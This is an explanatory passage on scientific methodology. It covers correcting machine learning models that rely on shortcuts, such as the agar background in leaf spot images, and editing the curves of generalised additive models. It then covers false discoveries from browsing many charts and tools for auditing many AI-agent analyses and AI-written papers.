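Schramowski and colleagues then turned to a real scientific problem, detecting leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and imaged each disc on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths, including infrared. Of the 2,410 samples, 1,906 were infected, and about half of the infected tissue had visible spots. They kept all the images of each disc together in either the training set or the test set, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising individual leaves.

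The network reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for healthy and infected leaves, so answering "infected" every time would score 50%. The 99% looked too good for such a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that the network used large areas of the leaf for healthy samples but the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

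A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. This rule gave a mask for every image, so nobody had to judge the images one at a time. The team retrained the network with a version of the RRR loss that applies the penalty to the layer the heatmaps come from, instead of to the pixels. They also tested the network on images whose backgrounds they had replaced with a uniform average.

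| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to its average | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of the full image | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

The correction lowered accuracy by four points on the original images, where using the agar helps. On the altered images, the corrected network did better than the uncorrected one, which in one of the two tests did no better than giving every leaf the same answer. The corrected network also lost accuracy when the background changed, so it may still have used the agar a little, or the uniform backgrounds may have been too unlike its training data. Leaves from a field or another laboratory would have been a better test.

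After the correction, the heatmaps for infected leaves often highlighted the leaf spots. The biologist hadn't specified the spots, since the penalty only ruled out the background and the network could still use any part of the leaf. But the team chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the heatmaps, so it is somewhat less impressive that they look good.

The correction failed with ordinary colour images. The team tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network never fully ignored the background. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that colour images don't contain. Penalising a model for using the wrong features works well only if the data contain suitable features it can use instead.

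### What later tests found

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six correction methods, including counterexamples and the RRR loss, in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). On clothing pictures with a planted square, the RRR loss raised test accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, about what a network achieved when the pictures had no square. It needed only a few dozen marked pictures to overcome the square, while counterexamples needed considerably more. Partial marks worked nearly as well as complete ones for most methods, but much worse for counterexamples, because the copies still contained part of the square.

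A scientist can easily overestimate a correction by checking it with the explanation method used in training. Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly different heatmaps highlighted the planted square in the clothing pictures:

| Explanation method | Before correction | After RRR |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients (used in training) | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.8 | 24.2 |
| LIME | 57.6 | 27.4 |

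Anyone who looked only at input gradients would think the problem had gone completely. The other two methods still highlighted the square even though the network's accuracy had fully recovered, so those methods may be partly wrong. Accuracy on data without the shortcut is a better check than any heatmap.

Another useful check is to compare the effects of correct and random marks. One of the six methods raised accuracy on pictures of digits by 18.2 points with correct marks and by 17.8 with random ones, so the improvement evidently owed little to the user's knowledge. The RRR loss passed this test, raising accuracy by 19.9 points with correct marks and only 3.3 with random ones.

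On photographs of skin lesions, none of the six methods improved accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues had marked the coloured patches in some of the photographs. When the RRR loss suppressed the model's use of these patches, the heatmaps revealed another shortcut, the dark corners of the images. This discovery was useful, but it also means a user may have to correct the model several times without knowing how many corrections remain.

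All of these methods depend on somebody noticing that the model is using the wrong reason. In an online study by Schramowski and colleagues, 106 people watched an AI learn a simple rule about black-and-white patterns. As its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, people became more confident that it had learned the right rule, except when the explanations pointed to a wrong one. But the researchers had told everyone the right rule at the start. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) warns that explanations may not help in the harder case, when users don't know what to look for.

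### Reshaping a curve by hand

Retraining can change a model in ways its user didn't ask for. A generalised additive model allows a more direct approach, because it adds up one curve per feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_{j}f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $x_j$. Raising part of one curve raises the log odds by a known amount for every case in that range and does not affect other cases.

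*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, an interface for making such edits. The user can select part of a curve with the mouse and drag it, flatten it, set it to zero, join its ends with a straight line, or force it to rise or fall throughout. The interface immediately updates the model's accuracy for all cases and for those in the selected range. It also shows how the affected cases differ from the rest, for example if most of them are women.

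Suppose a chemist has a model of this kind for peptides and loads 1,000 measured peptides into the tool. The chemist expects each additional nitrogen–hydrogen group in the backbone to make it harder for a peptide to cross a membrane, but the model's curve has a bump at five groups.

| N–H groups | Peptides | Curve before | Curve after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 60 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
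| 5 | 20 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 30 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The chemist selects the values for four and five groups and clicks the button that prevents the curve from rising. The software makes the smallest change that will do this, which is to replace both values with their average, weighted by the number of peptides:

$$\frac{60\times(-0.6)+20\times(-0.2)}{80}=-0.5$$

If a peptide has five groups and its other terms add up to +0.3, the edit lowers its log odds from +0.1 to −0.2 and its predicted chance of crossing from 52% to 45%, so the model now classes it as impermeable. If this happens to six of the 20 peptides, and four of those six did cross the membrane in the laboratory, the edit corrects two predictions and spoils four. Accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points over all 1,000 peptides, but by 2.5 points over the 80 selected peptides.

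Wang and colleagues, who include physicians, made similar edits to a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The predicted risk fell sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. They flattened the risk curve at these ages because they feared that very old patients would otherwise miss out on care. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and caused the model to misclassify two more patients, lowering overall accuracy by 0.0004. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so this wasn't an independent test of the edited model.

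The model also gave patients with asthma a lower risk, probably because they had received earlier and more intensive care. The team set this effect to zero, which would raise a predicted risk of 10% to about 12%. But such an edit leaves the other curves unchanged. If another feature, such as an inhaler prescription, also identifies people with asthma, its curve may still lower their predicted risk.

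Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment and gave it top marks for enjoyment, but they disagreed about when to use it, so the final model would depend on who edited it. The model scored people with almost no debt below those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since people who have never borrowed lack experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to keep the curve simple and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another wanted to ask a finance expert first.

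### Where else people put their knowledge

Marking explanations and reshaping curves are unusual ways to influence a model. For *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues screened 255 papers from a decade of the main visualisation conference and analysed 184 in detail. Among the tools for developing models, the most common action was adjusting training settings such as the learning rate (39 workflows), followed by changing the features (28), selecting which cases to use (25) and editing the data (20). In another 36 papers, people could add or correct labels.

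In 60.3% of the papers, users took a concrete action within the tool. Another 12.5% reported actions outside it, often in program code, while 12.0% described only hypothetical actions and 15.2% reported none. Xing and colleagues want every explanation to suggest a next step, though they also ask whether understanding alone is sometimes enough. For scientists, the best next step may be to run an experiment rather than change the model.

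Most of the tools helped people evaluate a finished model, and far fewer helped them prepare the data, where a problem like the agar begins. Only about 15 of the papers described tools that let users save, restore or manage earlier versions of a model. Xing and colleagues counted what people did with the tools, not whether the models improved, though they call their findings unequivocal evidence of the merits of visual tools. They also left out papers that applied machine learning to a particular subject without using visualisation to support the model itself, so tools for scientific work may differ.

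### When the odd result is true

Every correction moves a model towards what the person making it already believes. If that belief is wrong, the correction may remove the most interesting thing the model had learned. In the peptide example, molecules with five nitrogen–hydrogen groups might tend to fold so that the hydrogens point inwards, which would help them cross the membrane. The four spoiled predictions hint at this, but the edited curve would no longer show it.

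The drop in risk after the age of 100 might also be real. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the tool, suggests that people who live that long may have "good genes" for recovering from pneumonia. Two other types of model trained on the same records showed the same drop, so it probably comes from the data rather than a quirk of one model. The drop could still be due to a few unusual patients.

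Whether to remove a pattern depends on what the model is for. A hospital that uses the pneumonia model to decide whom to admit should remove the asthma effect. A researcher should keep it and investigate, because if intensive care does explain the effect, other patients might benefit from the same care.

Corrections are safest when they draw on knowledge of how the data were collected. The biologist knew that leaves in a field don't lie on agar, and no discovery about leaf spot could change that. Even if the fungus had altered the agar, making the signal a real trace of infection, the signal would be no use in a field. A correction based on the rule that every extra nitrogen–hydrogen group makes crossing harder is riskier, because the rule is a claim about nature that the data might refute.

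Broad corrections are riskier than narrow ones. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied penalties that don't need anyone to identify the shortcut. Some penalise every feature that experts haven't already recognised as a cause. These can weaken shortcuts, but they also weaken real causes that nobody has recognised yet, which are what a scientist hopes to find. One common type, which favours models with few features, can keep the shortcut and drop the real cause when the two are closely correlated. The RRR loss is more selective because a person marks what to penalise, but a careless mark could also weaken a real cause.

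Correcting a model, like choosing among equally good models, adds no evidence for the belief that motivated the correction. If the chemist forces the curve to fall, a falling curve in the published paper shows only that the interface applied the correction.

### Keeping the unedited model

The simplest safeguard is to keep the original model and run it alongside the edited one. Cases where their predictions differ show what the correction has changed and are good candidates for an experiment. For example, the chemist could make several new peptides, some with four nitrogen–hydrogen groups and some with five, that are otherwise as similar as possible. If those with five groups cross more easily, the chemist should restore the bump in the curve.

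Held-out data from the same laboratory can't show whether a correction was right when the suspected problem comes from how that laboratory works. The network that relied on agar scored 99% on such data and lost accuracy when the biologist corrected it. Data from another site are much more useful if the site differs in the relevant way. A second laboratory that also grew its samples on agar might repeat the problem, while photographs from a field would expose it. If the original model does better than the edited one even there, the scientist should suspect that the correction removed a real signal.

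Each edit also needs a written reason. GAM Changer stores every edit with a time and a message, lets users return to any earlier version, and requires them to confirm all edits before saving. One participant in the study, whose company has its models audited, thought this history would help with the documentation. The automatic message only describes the change, so the user has to add the reason and, in scientific work, should say what kind of reason it is. In a model of sepsis in children, for instance, a physician removed a peak in risk at 96°F because it made no physiological sense. The same physician kept the risk high for blood pressures that were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case. Without that explanation, a reader could mistake the second decision for a claim about physiology.

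The log should also record what the scientist would accept as evidence against the edit, ideally before anyone looks at data from the second site. A colleague can test an entry like "Restore the bump if peptides with five groups cross more often than those with four", but not one like "Doesn't match theory".

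## Keeping chance patterns from becoming findings

The bump at five nitrogen–hydrogen groups, which the chemist was tempted to edit away, may be due to chance rather than a fault in the model or a fact about membranes. It is based on only 20 peptides. Suppose 9 of them crossed the membrane (45%), compared with 21 of the 60 peptides with four groups (35%). Even if the number of groups made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five. The chemist noticed the bump because it stood out, but a screen with enough curves will usually show something that stands out by chance.

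A test with a 5% threshold raises a false alarm on pure noise one time in 20. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64$$

The more comparisons someone makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look meaningful by chance. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. People browsing charts seldom run formal tests, but they compare each chart with their idea of something interesting, which has much the same effect. Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, imagines a charity worker who looks at ten years of records to see which thank-you gifts bring donors back. One year looks different, and a test on that year alone gives a p-value of 0.028, even though the data are random. After a correction for all ten comparisons, the p-value is about 0.3.

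An explanation interface offers more choices than an ordinary charting tool. With three equally good models, three explanation methods, two baselines and five subgroups of peptides, a chemist can draw 90 versions of the same chart. The versions overlap heavily, so the formula above doesn't apply directly, but the chemist still has many chances to find a pattern.

It is also harder to tell when an explanation shows only noise. A model can learn chance patterns from its training data, and any faithful explanation will then include them. Attribution charts don't come with a p-value, and some feature always ranks first. The chemist can estimate a rough baseline by shuffling the measured outcomes among the peptides, which breaks any real link with the features, then retraining the model and recording the largest average attribution. Repeating this a hundred times shows how large the top attribution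 tends to be by chance.

### Twenty-eight people and a known truth

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often people's discoveries in charts are false. They gave 28 university students a drag-and-drop charting tool and up to 15 minutes with a dataset about shoppers or sleep, and asked them for "any reliable observations". All the students had taken introductory statistics and had some experience of data analysis.

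The data were synthetic. For each participant, software randomly paired the 10 or 12 attributes, gave each pair a correlation of random strength, and left attributes from different pairs unrelated. It then drew 300 or 1,000 records.

An insight was a statement that a participant typed into the tool's notes and that applied beyond the records on screen. The researchers dropped six statements that relied on outside knowledge, merely read off numbers or misread the display, which left an average of 5.5 insights per person. They could check about 70% of the insights against the rules used to generate the data. For the others, such as a claim about the average age in one region, they generated 100 million records from the same rules and tested the insights on those.

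| Average per participant | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a pattern exists | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Claims that there is no pattern | 1.25 | 0.04 |

On average, 62.5% of a person's insights were wrong. The average *false discovery rate*, the share of claims that a pattern exists that are false, was 74%.

Nearly all the claims of no pattern were correct, but that was easy to achieve. Only 6 of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 attributes were related, so a person who picked pairs at random would be right 91% of the time by denying a relationship and wrong 91% of the time by claiming one. When participants claimed relationships, they apparently did better than chance, but not well enough for anyone to act on their notes.

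The researchers then turned each insight into a statistical test and tried three ways of confirming it. Garg and Wang's lecture slides on the study, *CS 8803-MDS Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (2022), give the false discovery rate for each. Testing on the data the participant had explored gave a rate of 11%. Correcting for every comparison the participant had made lowered this to 6%, close to the 4.6% from testing on fresh data.

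The correction was the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}\times 0.05$$

That result and all results ranked before it pass. If a scientist makes 20 comparisons and only one stands out, its p-value has to be 0.0025 or less to pass.

To apply the correction, the researchers had to identify the comparisons that nobody had written down, about 22 per person. They replayed each session with eye-tracking data and asked the participant at every step what they had been looking for. Few laboratories would do that much work, so in practice software would have to count the comparisons.

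### What known-truth data leave out

Data whose true patterns are known provide a strong test of an interface because researchers can mark every claim users make as right or wrong. With real data, researchers often count insights or ask experts to rate them, so a convincing false insight can score as well as a true one.

However, the false discovery rate in such a study depends on how many real patterns the researchers put in. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, describe an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real. If the tests detect 80% of the real correlations and raise false alarms on 5% of the rest, the analyst gets 8 true discoveries and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of the discoveries are false. With 50 real correlations, the same tests would give 40 true discoveries and 2.5 false ones, or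 6%. The 74% rate from the student experiment therefore doesn't predict the rate in a chemistry laboratory, where theory has already ruled out many unlikely candidates.

Random pairing also makes expertise useless. A sleep researcher would expect stress to affect sleep, but the two might be unrelated in these datasets. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Odds and Insights* that the participants also had little reason to be cautious, because the charts didn't show uncertainty and there was no penalty for a false insight.

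Sarma and colleagues changed both conditions. Their 180 participants judged which sales regions were profitable on average, using figures from 20 of each region's 200 shops. Marking a region as profitable won 50 points if it was and lost 150 if it wasn't. Each screen showed 12, 16 or 20 regions. Some participants saw the shops as dots, others the average with a 50% confidence interval, and others a curve of the average's likely values.

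Participants who saw intervals or curves made fewer false discoveries than uncorrected tests of each region would have, but more than tests with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Those who saw only dots did worse than the uncorrected tests. A proper correction gets stricter as more regions are shown, but participants' false positive rate was about the same with 20 regions as with 12. Error bands on an explanation should therefore help, but users probably won't allow for the number of charts they have seen.

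To test an explanation interface against known answers, researchers would need to know both which patterns are real in the data and which patterns the model learned. If a user reported a false pattern, researchers could then tell whether the model had learned it or the user had misread the chart.

### Software that keeps count

Zhao and colleagues built AWARE, a system that treats filtered charts, but not unfiltered ones, as hypotheses while the user explores. If the user filters a chart, say to peptides with large rings, the software tests whether the filter makes a difference. If the user places two charts with opposite filters side by side, it instead tests whether the two groups differ. The user can change or delete any of these hypotheses, which matters because the software can only guess what the user wanted to know.

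Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but an explorer wants an answer after each chart. AWARE uses *alpha-investing*, which gives the user a budget for false alarms. In its standard form, the budget $W$ changes after test $j$ as follows:

$$W_{j+1}=\begin{cases}W_j+0.05 & \text{if the test is significant}\\[4pt] W_j-\dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the threshold for that test. Suppose a chemist starts with 0.0475 and tests every chart at a threshold of 0.01. Each failure costs 0.0101, so after four failures the chemist has 0.0071 left and can't afford a fifth test at 0.01. A discovery would have added 0.05. Idle questions early in a session therefore leave less for good ones later, and Zhao and colleagues developed new spending rules to suit exploration.

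They report that the rules controlled false discoveries in experiments on real and synthetic data. But Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, note that the approach still needed validation with human analysts. An explanation interface could count subgroup filters in the same way. It would also have to count each switch of model, method or baseline, and would need a test for each chart, such as a comparison with models trained on shuffled outcomes.

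### Recording a belief before the data appear

Koonchanok and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, asking people what they expect before showing them the data. Their 80 online participants answered 16 questions, such as how programmers' income relates to their free time. Half first tilted a line on an empty chart to show the relationship they expected and set a slider to show how sure they were. They then saw a sample next to their prediction. The other half saw only the sample. All participants then described the true relationship in words.

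Most of the 16 samples had nine points, and six of the samples were misleading. People who had recorded a belief were right 54.0% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Their false discovery rate was also lower, but 47.2% of the relationships they claimed were still false, compared with 53.5% for the others. Recording a belief took hardly any extra time.

The study's design favoured this remedy because the "true" relationships were based on common belief. The researchers had asked 40 other people what they believed and kept the questions with a clear average answer. Relying on common belief was therefore a good strategy in the study, but it could do harm when a true result contradicts that belief. People who had recorded a belief were more sceptical of large, reliable samples, and one wrote, "I think that the sample is wrong in some sense." This evidence is weak because each person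 saw only two large samples.

A second experiment, with 120 people, tested whether colouring the points that contradicted the person's belief or adding an uncertainty band would counter the problem. Neither reliably improved accuracy. For a scientist, the better reason to record a belief may be to prevent hindsight bias. For example, a chemist who has sketched a falling curve can't later claim to have expected a bump.

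### Is exploring the same as testing?

Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, agree that people draw unwarranted conclusions from charts, but doubt that anyone can separate exploration cleanly from confirmation. A pattern is surprising only if it differs from what someone expected, so even casual browsing involves a model, usually an unstated one. They also cite arguments that some research maps where an effect might occur, and that failing to find it in one place doesn't count against the theory behind it.

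They treat an exploratory chart as a *model check*. The analyst states a model, simulates data from it and compares the simulations with the real data. The aim is to learn how the model falls short, which a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" doesn't show. The analyst then improves the model and checks again.

For the peptides, the chemist might state that each extra nitrogen–hydrogen group lowers the log odds of crossing by the same amount. Software would simulate outcomes for the same 1,000 peptides under that assumption, refit the curve, and repeat this many times. If the simulated curves often have bumps as large as the one in the real curve, the chemist has no reason yet to add a bump to the theory.

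The *line-up*, a method from statistics that Koonchanok and colleagues describe, turns such a comparison into a test. The software hides the real chart among 19 charts of simulated data, and someone who hasn't seen the real one tries to pick it out. A guess would succeed 5% of the time. The method would suit explanations well because it works for charts that have no p-value. But the simulated data must be realistic. If a weather model's real attributions form smooth regions and the simulated ones look like static, anyone can pick out the real map just because weather varies smoothly, even if the map shows no other pattern.

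Hullman and Gelman argue that a formal theory is useful even if incomplete, because experiments can show where its predictions fail. Their article is conceptual, so it doesn't show that model checks reduce false discoveries. Changing the theory also doesn't remove the problem of selection, because someone who checks 90 charts against a correct model will find that a few look surprising by chance. Model checks seem the better guide to what to do next during exploration, but a claim in a published paper still needs new data or a count of what the scientist looked at.

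Data used to test a hypothesis must be new to the model as well as to the scientist, or the explanation may show noise that the model has memorised. Reusing the data also weakens the test. If a chemist keeps revising a hypothesis until it passes on the same held-out peptides, those peptides have become part of the exploration. Splitting the data leaves less for both exploration and testing, which is a serious problem when each measurement takes days.

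### When agents explore the forking paths

An AI agent can carry out a whole analysis, from cleaning the data to writing the report, and a scientist can run hundreds of agents on one question. If 200 analyses each use a valid 5% test for an effect that doesn't exist, an average of ten will report one. Anyone who sees only one of those ten reports can't tell that the other 190 analyses found nothing.

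Even honest analysts can reach very different results from the same data. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which 29 research teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). When Bertran, Fogliato and Wu later gave such questions to LLM agents, the answers varied about as much. The answers also changed with the agents' instructions, even among analyses with sound methods, so checking each report for errors won't reveal that someone has steered the results as a whole.

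ForkSCOPE charts the choices behind such a collection. An LLM extracts every decision from each analysis's code and report, along with the lines of code that carry it out. It then groups decisions that do the same thing into *options*, and groups rival options into *forks*. Two options are rivals if the LLM judges that one competent analyst could not do both in the same script. For example, the main model can treat skin tone as a scale or as two groups, so those options are rivals. Adjusting for a player's position and adjusting for the league belong to different forks because an analyst can do both.

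Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 agent analyses and 19 human ones of the red-card data. It found 3,946 decisions, 777 options and 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. To find the important ones, they calculated an effective number of options,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

where $s_k$ is the share of analyses that took option $k$, with "never faced this choice" counted as an option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.2. Seventeen forks scored above 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses.

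A scientist can browse the forks, see how the analyses divided and open the code behind each choice. The viewer also shows how much each fork contributes to differences in the results, again using Shapley values. The choice of how to estimate standard errors contributed most to whether an analysis reported an effect. The viewer hides the direction in which each option pushes the result, so that users choose options they can defend rather than ones that give the answer they want.

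The evaluation tested the map but did not study its users. When Balaji and colleagues built the map twice from scratch, all 40 forks reached by more than ten analyses in one build reappeared in the other. Rare forks were unstable, and the total number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317 on identical input. The software could recover only about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the humans' from the written reports alone, which is a good reason to publish code.

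The forks predicted new cases modestly, accounting for 29% of the variation in the verdict and 8% in the size of the effect. These are associations, since nobody assigned the choices at random. The map covers one dataset and cost about $800 to make, and Balaji and colleagues haven't yet tested it with users.

### Deciding which AI-written studies to read

Some agents choose their own questions too. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a dashboard for people who oversee such a system. Pal and Mueller tried it on 103 papers from FARS, an automated research system that produced more than 166 papers while running continuously for about 417 hours. Another AI system had reviewed and scored each paper.

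The dashboard shows the spread of scores, how topics change over time, which fields do best and which weaknesses reviewers mention together. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, omitted related work or included too little statistical checking. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the score alone was little help in choosing what to read.

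For that purpose, Pal and Mueller plot each paper's review score against its novelty, which they define as

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{f_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of keywords in the paper and $f_k$ is how often keyword $k$ occurs in the collection. A paper whose three keywords occur once, twice and 50 times scores 0.51. Papers above the median on both measures are candidates for expert review. The formula rewards rare words, so an odd name for a familiar idea would also score well, and it compares papers only with others in the collection, not with the rest of science.

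No domain experts have formally evaluated the dashboard. Pal and Mueller warn that errors in the AI-written papers and the AI-written reviews may compound. Picking the most striking of 103 studies also brings back the problem of multiple comparisons, because it tends to favour the studies that chance helped most, especially if the reviewer can't detect a lucky result. It would help to have experts also read a few randomly chosen papers, to estimate how many good studies the map misses and whether those it highlights are better.

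### From a bump in a curve to an independent test

To guard against most of these problems, the chemist starts by sketching the expected curve before opening any chart, and saves the sketch with the date. The curve falls with every extra nitrogen–hydrogen group. The software then logs each chart the chemist opens, including the model, method, baseline and subgroup. By the time the bump at five groups turns up, the log lists 40 charts.

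The chemist next runs checks on the computer, which take little effort. The chemist looks for the bump in other models that predict equally well and in models trained on random resamples of the peptides. A colleague who hasn't seen the curve tries to pick it out of a line-up of 20. If the bump fails these checks, the chemist records it as a probable accident and moves on. If it passes, it is worth testing, but so far it has been seen only in the data that suggested it.

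The existing peptides can't provide that test. Even if the chemist had set aside a third of them at the start, only about seven of those would have had five nitrogen–hydrogen groups. Comparing new, unrelated peptides would be very expensive, because reliably distinguishing 35% from 45% would take about 375 of each kind. Matched pairs are far more efficient. In each pair, one peptide has five of the groups, and the other is identical except that a methyl group replaces one of those hydrogens, leaving four.

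Before making any of the peptides, the chemist writes: "In 15 pairs, the peptides with five groups will score higher on the logarithmic permeability scale than their partners, by about 0.4 on average. I will drop the idea if the 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 0.2." The prediction is risky because methylation usually helps a peptide to cross. If differences between partners typically vary by about 0.5, a test with 15 pairs has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.4. The chemist also fixes the list of pairs, the laboratory test and the statistical test, and gives the plan to a colleague.

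Someone else measures the 30 peptides in random order without knowing which have five groups, and the chemist runs the planned test once. If the average difference is 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.63, the result supports the prediction. It needs no correction for the 40 earlier charts because the chemist fixed a single test before the new data existed. An interval from −0.15 to 0.41 would be inconclusive, and the chemist should then report that and plan a larger study rather than search the 15 pairs for a subgroup that shows the effect.

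The chemist publishes the sketch, the log, the prediction and all 15 differences. The result doesn't depend on the model, but it applies only to peptides like those in the pairs. It also doesn't show why the fifth group helps. If the chemist thinks the hydrogens fold inwards, testing that idea requires a separate prediction and a measurement of the peptides' shapes.
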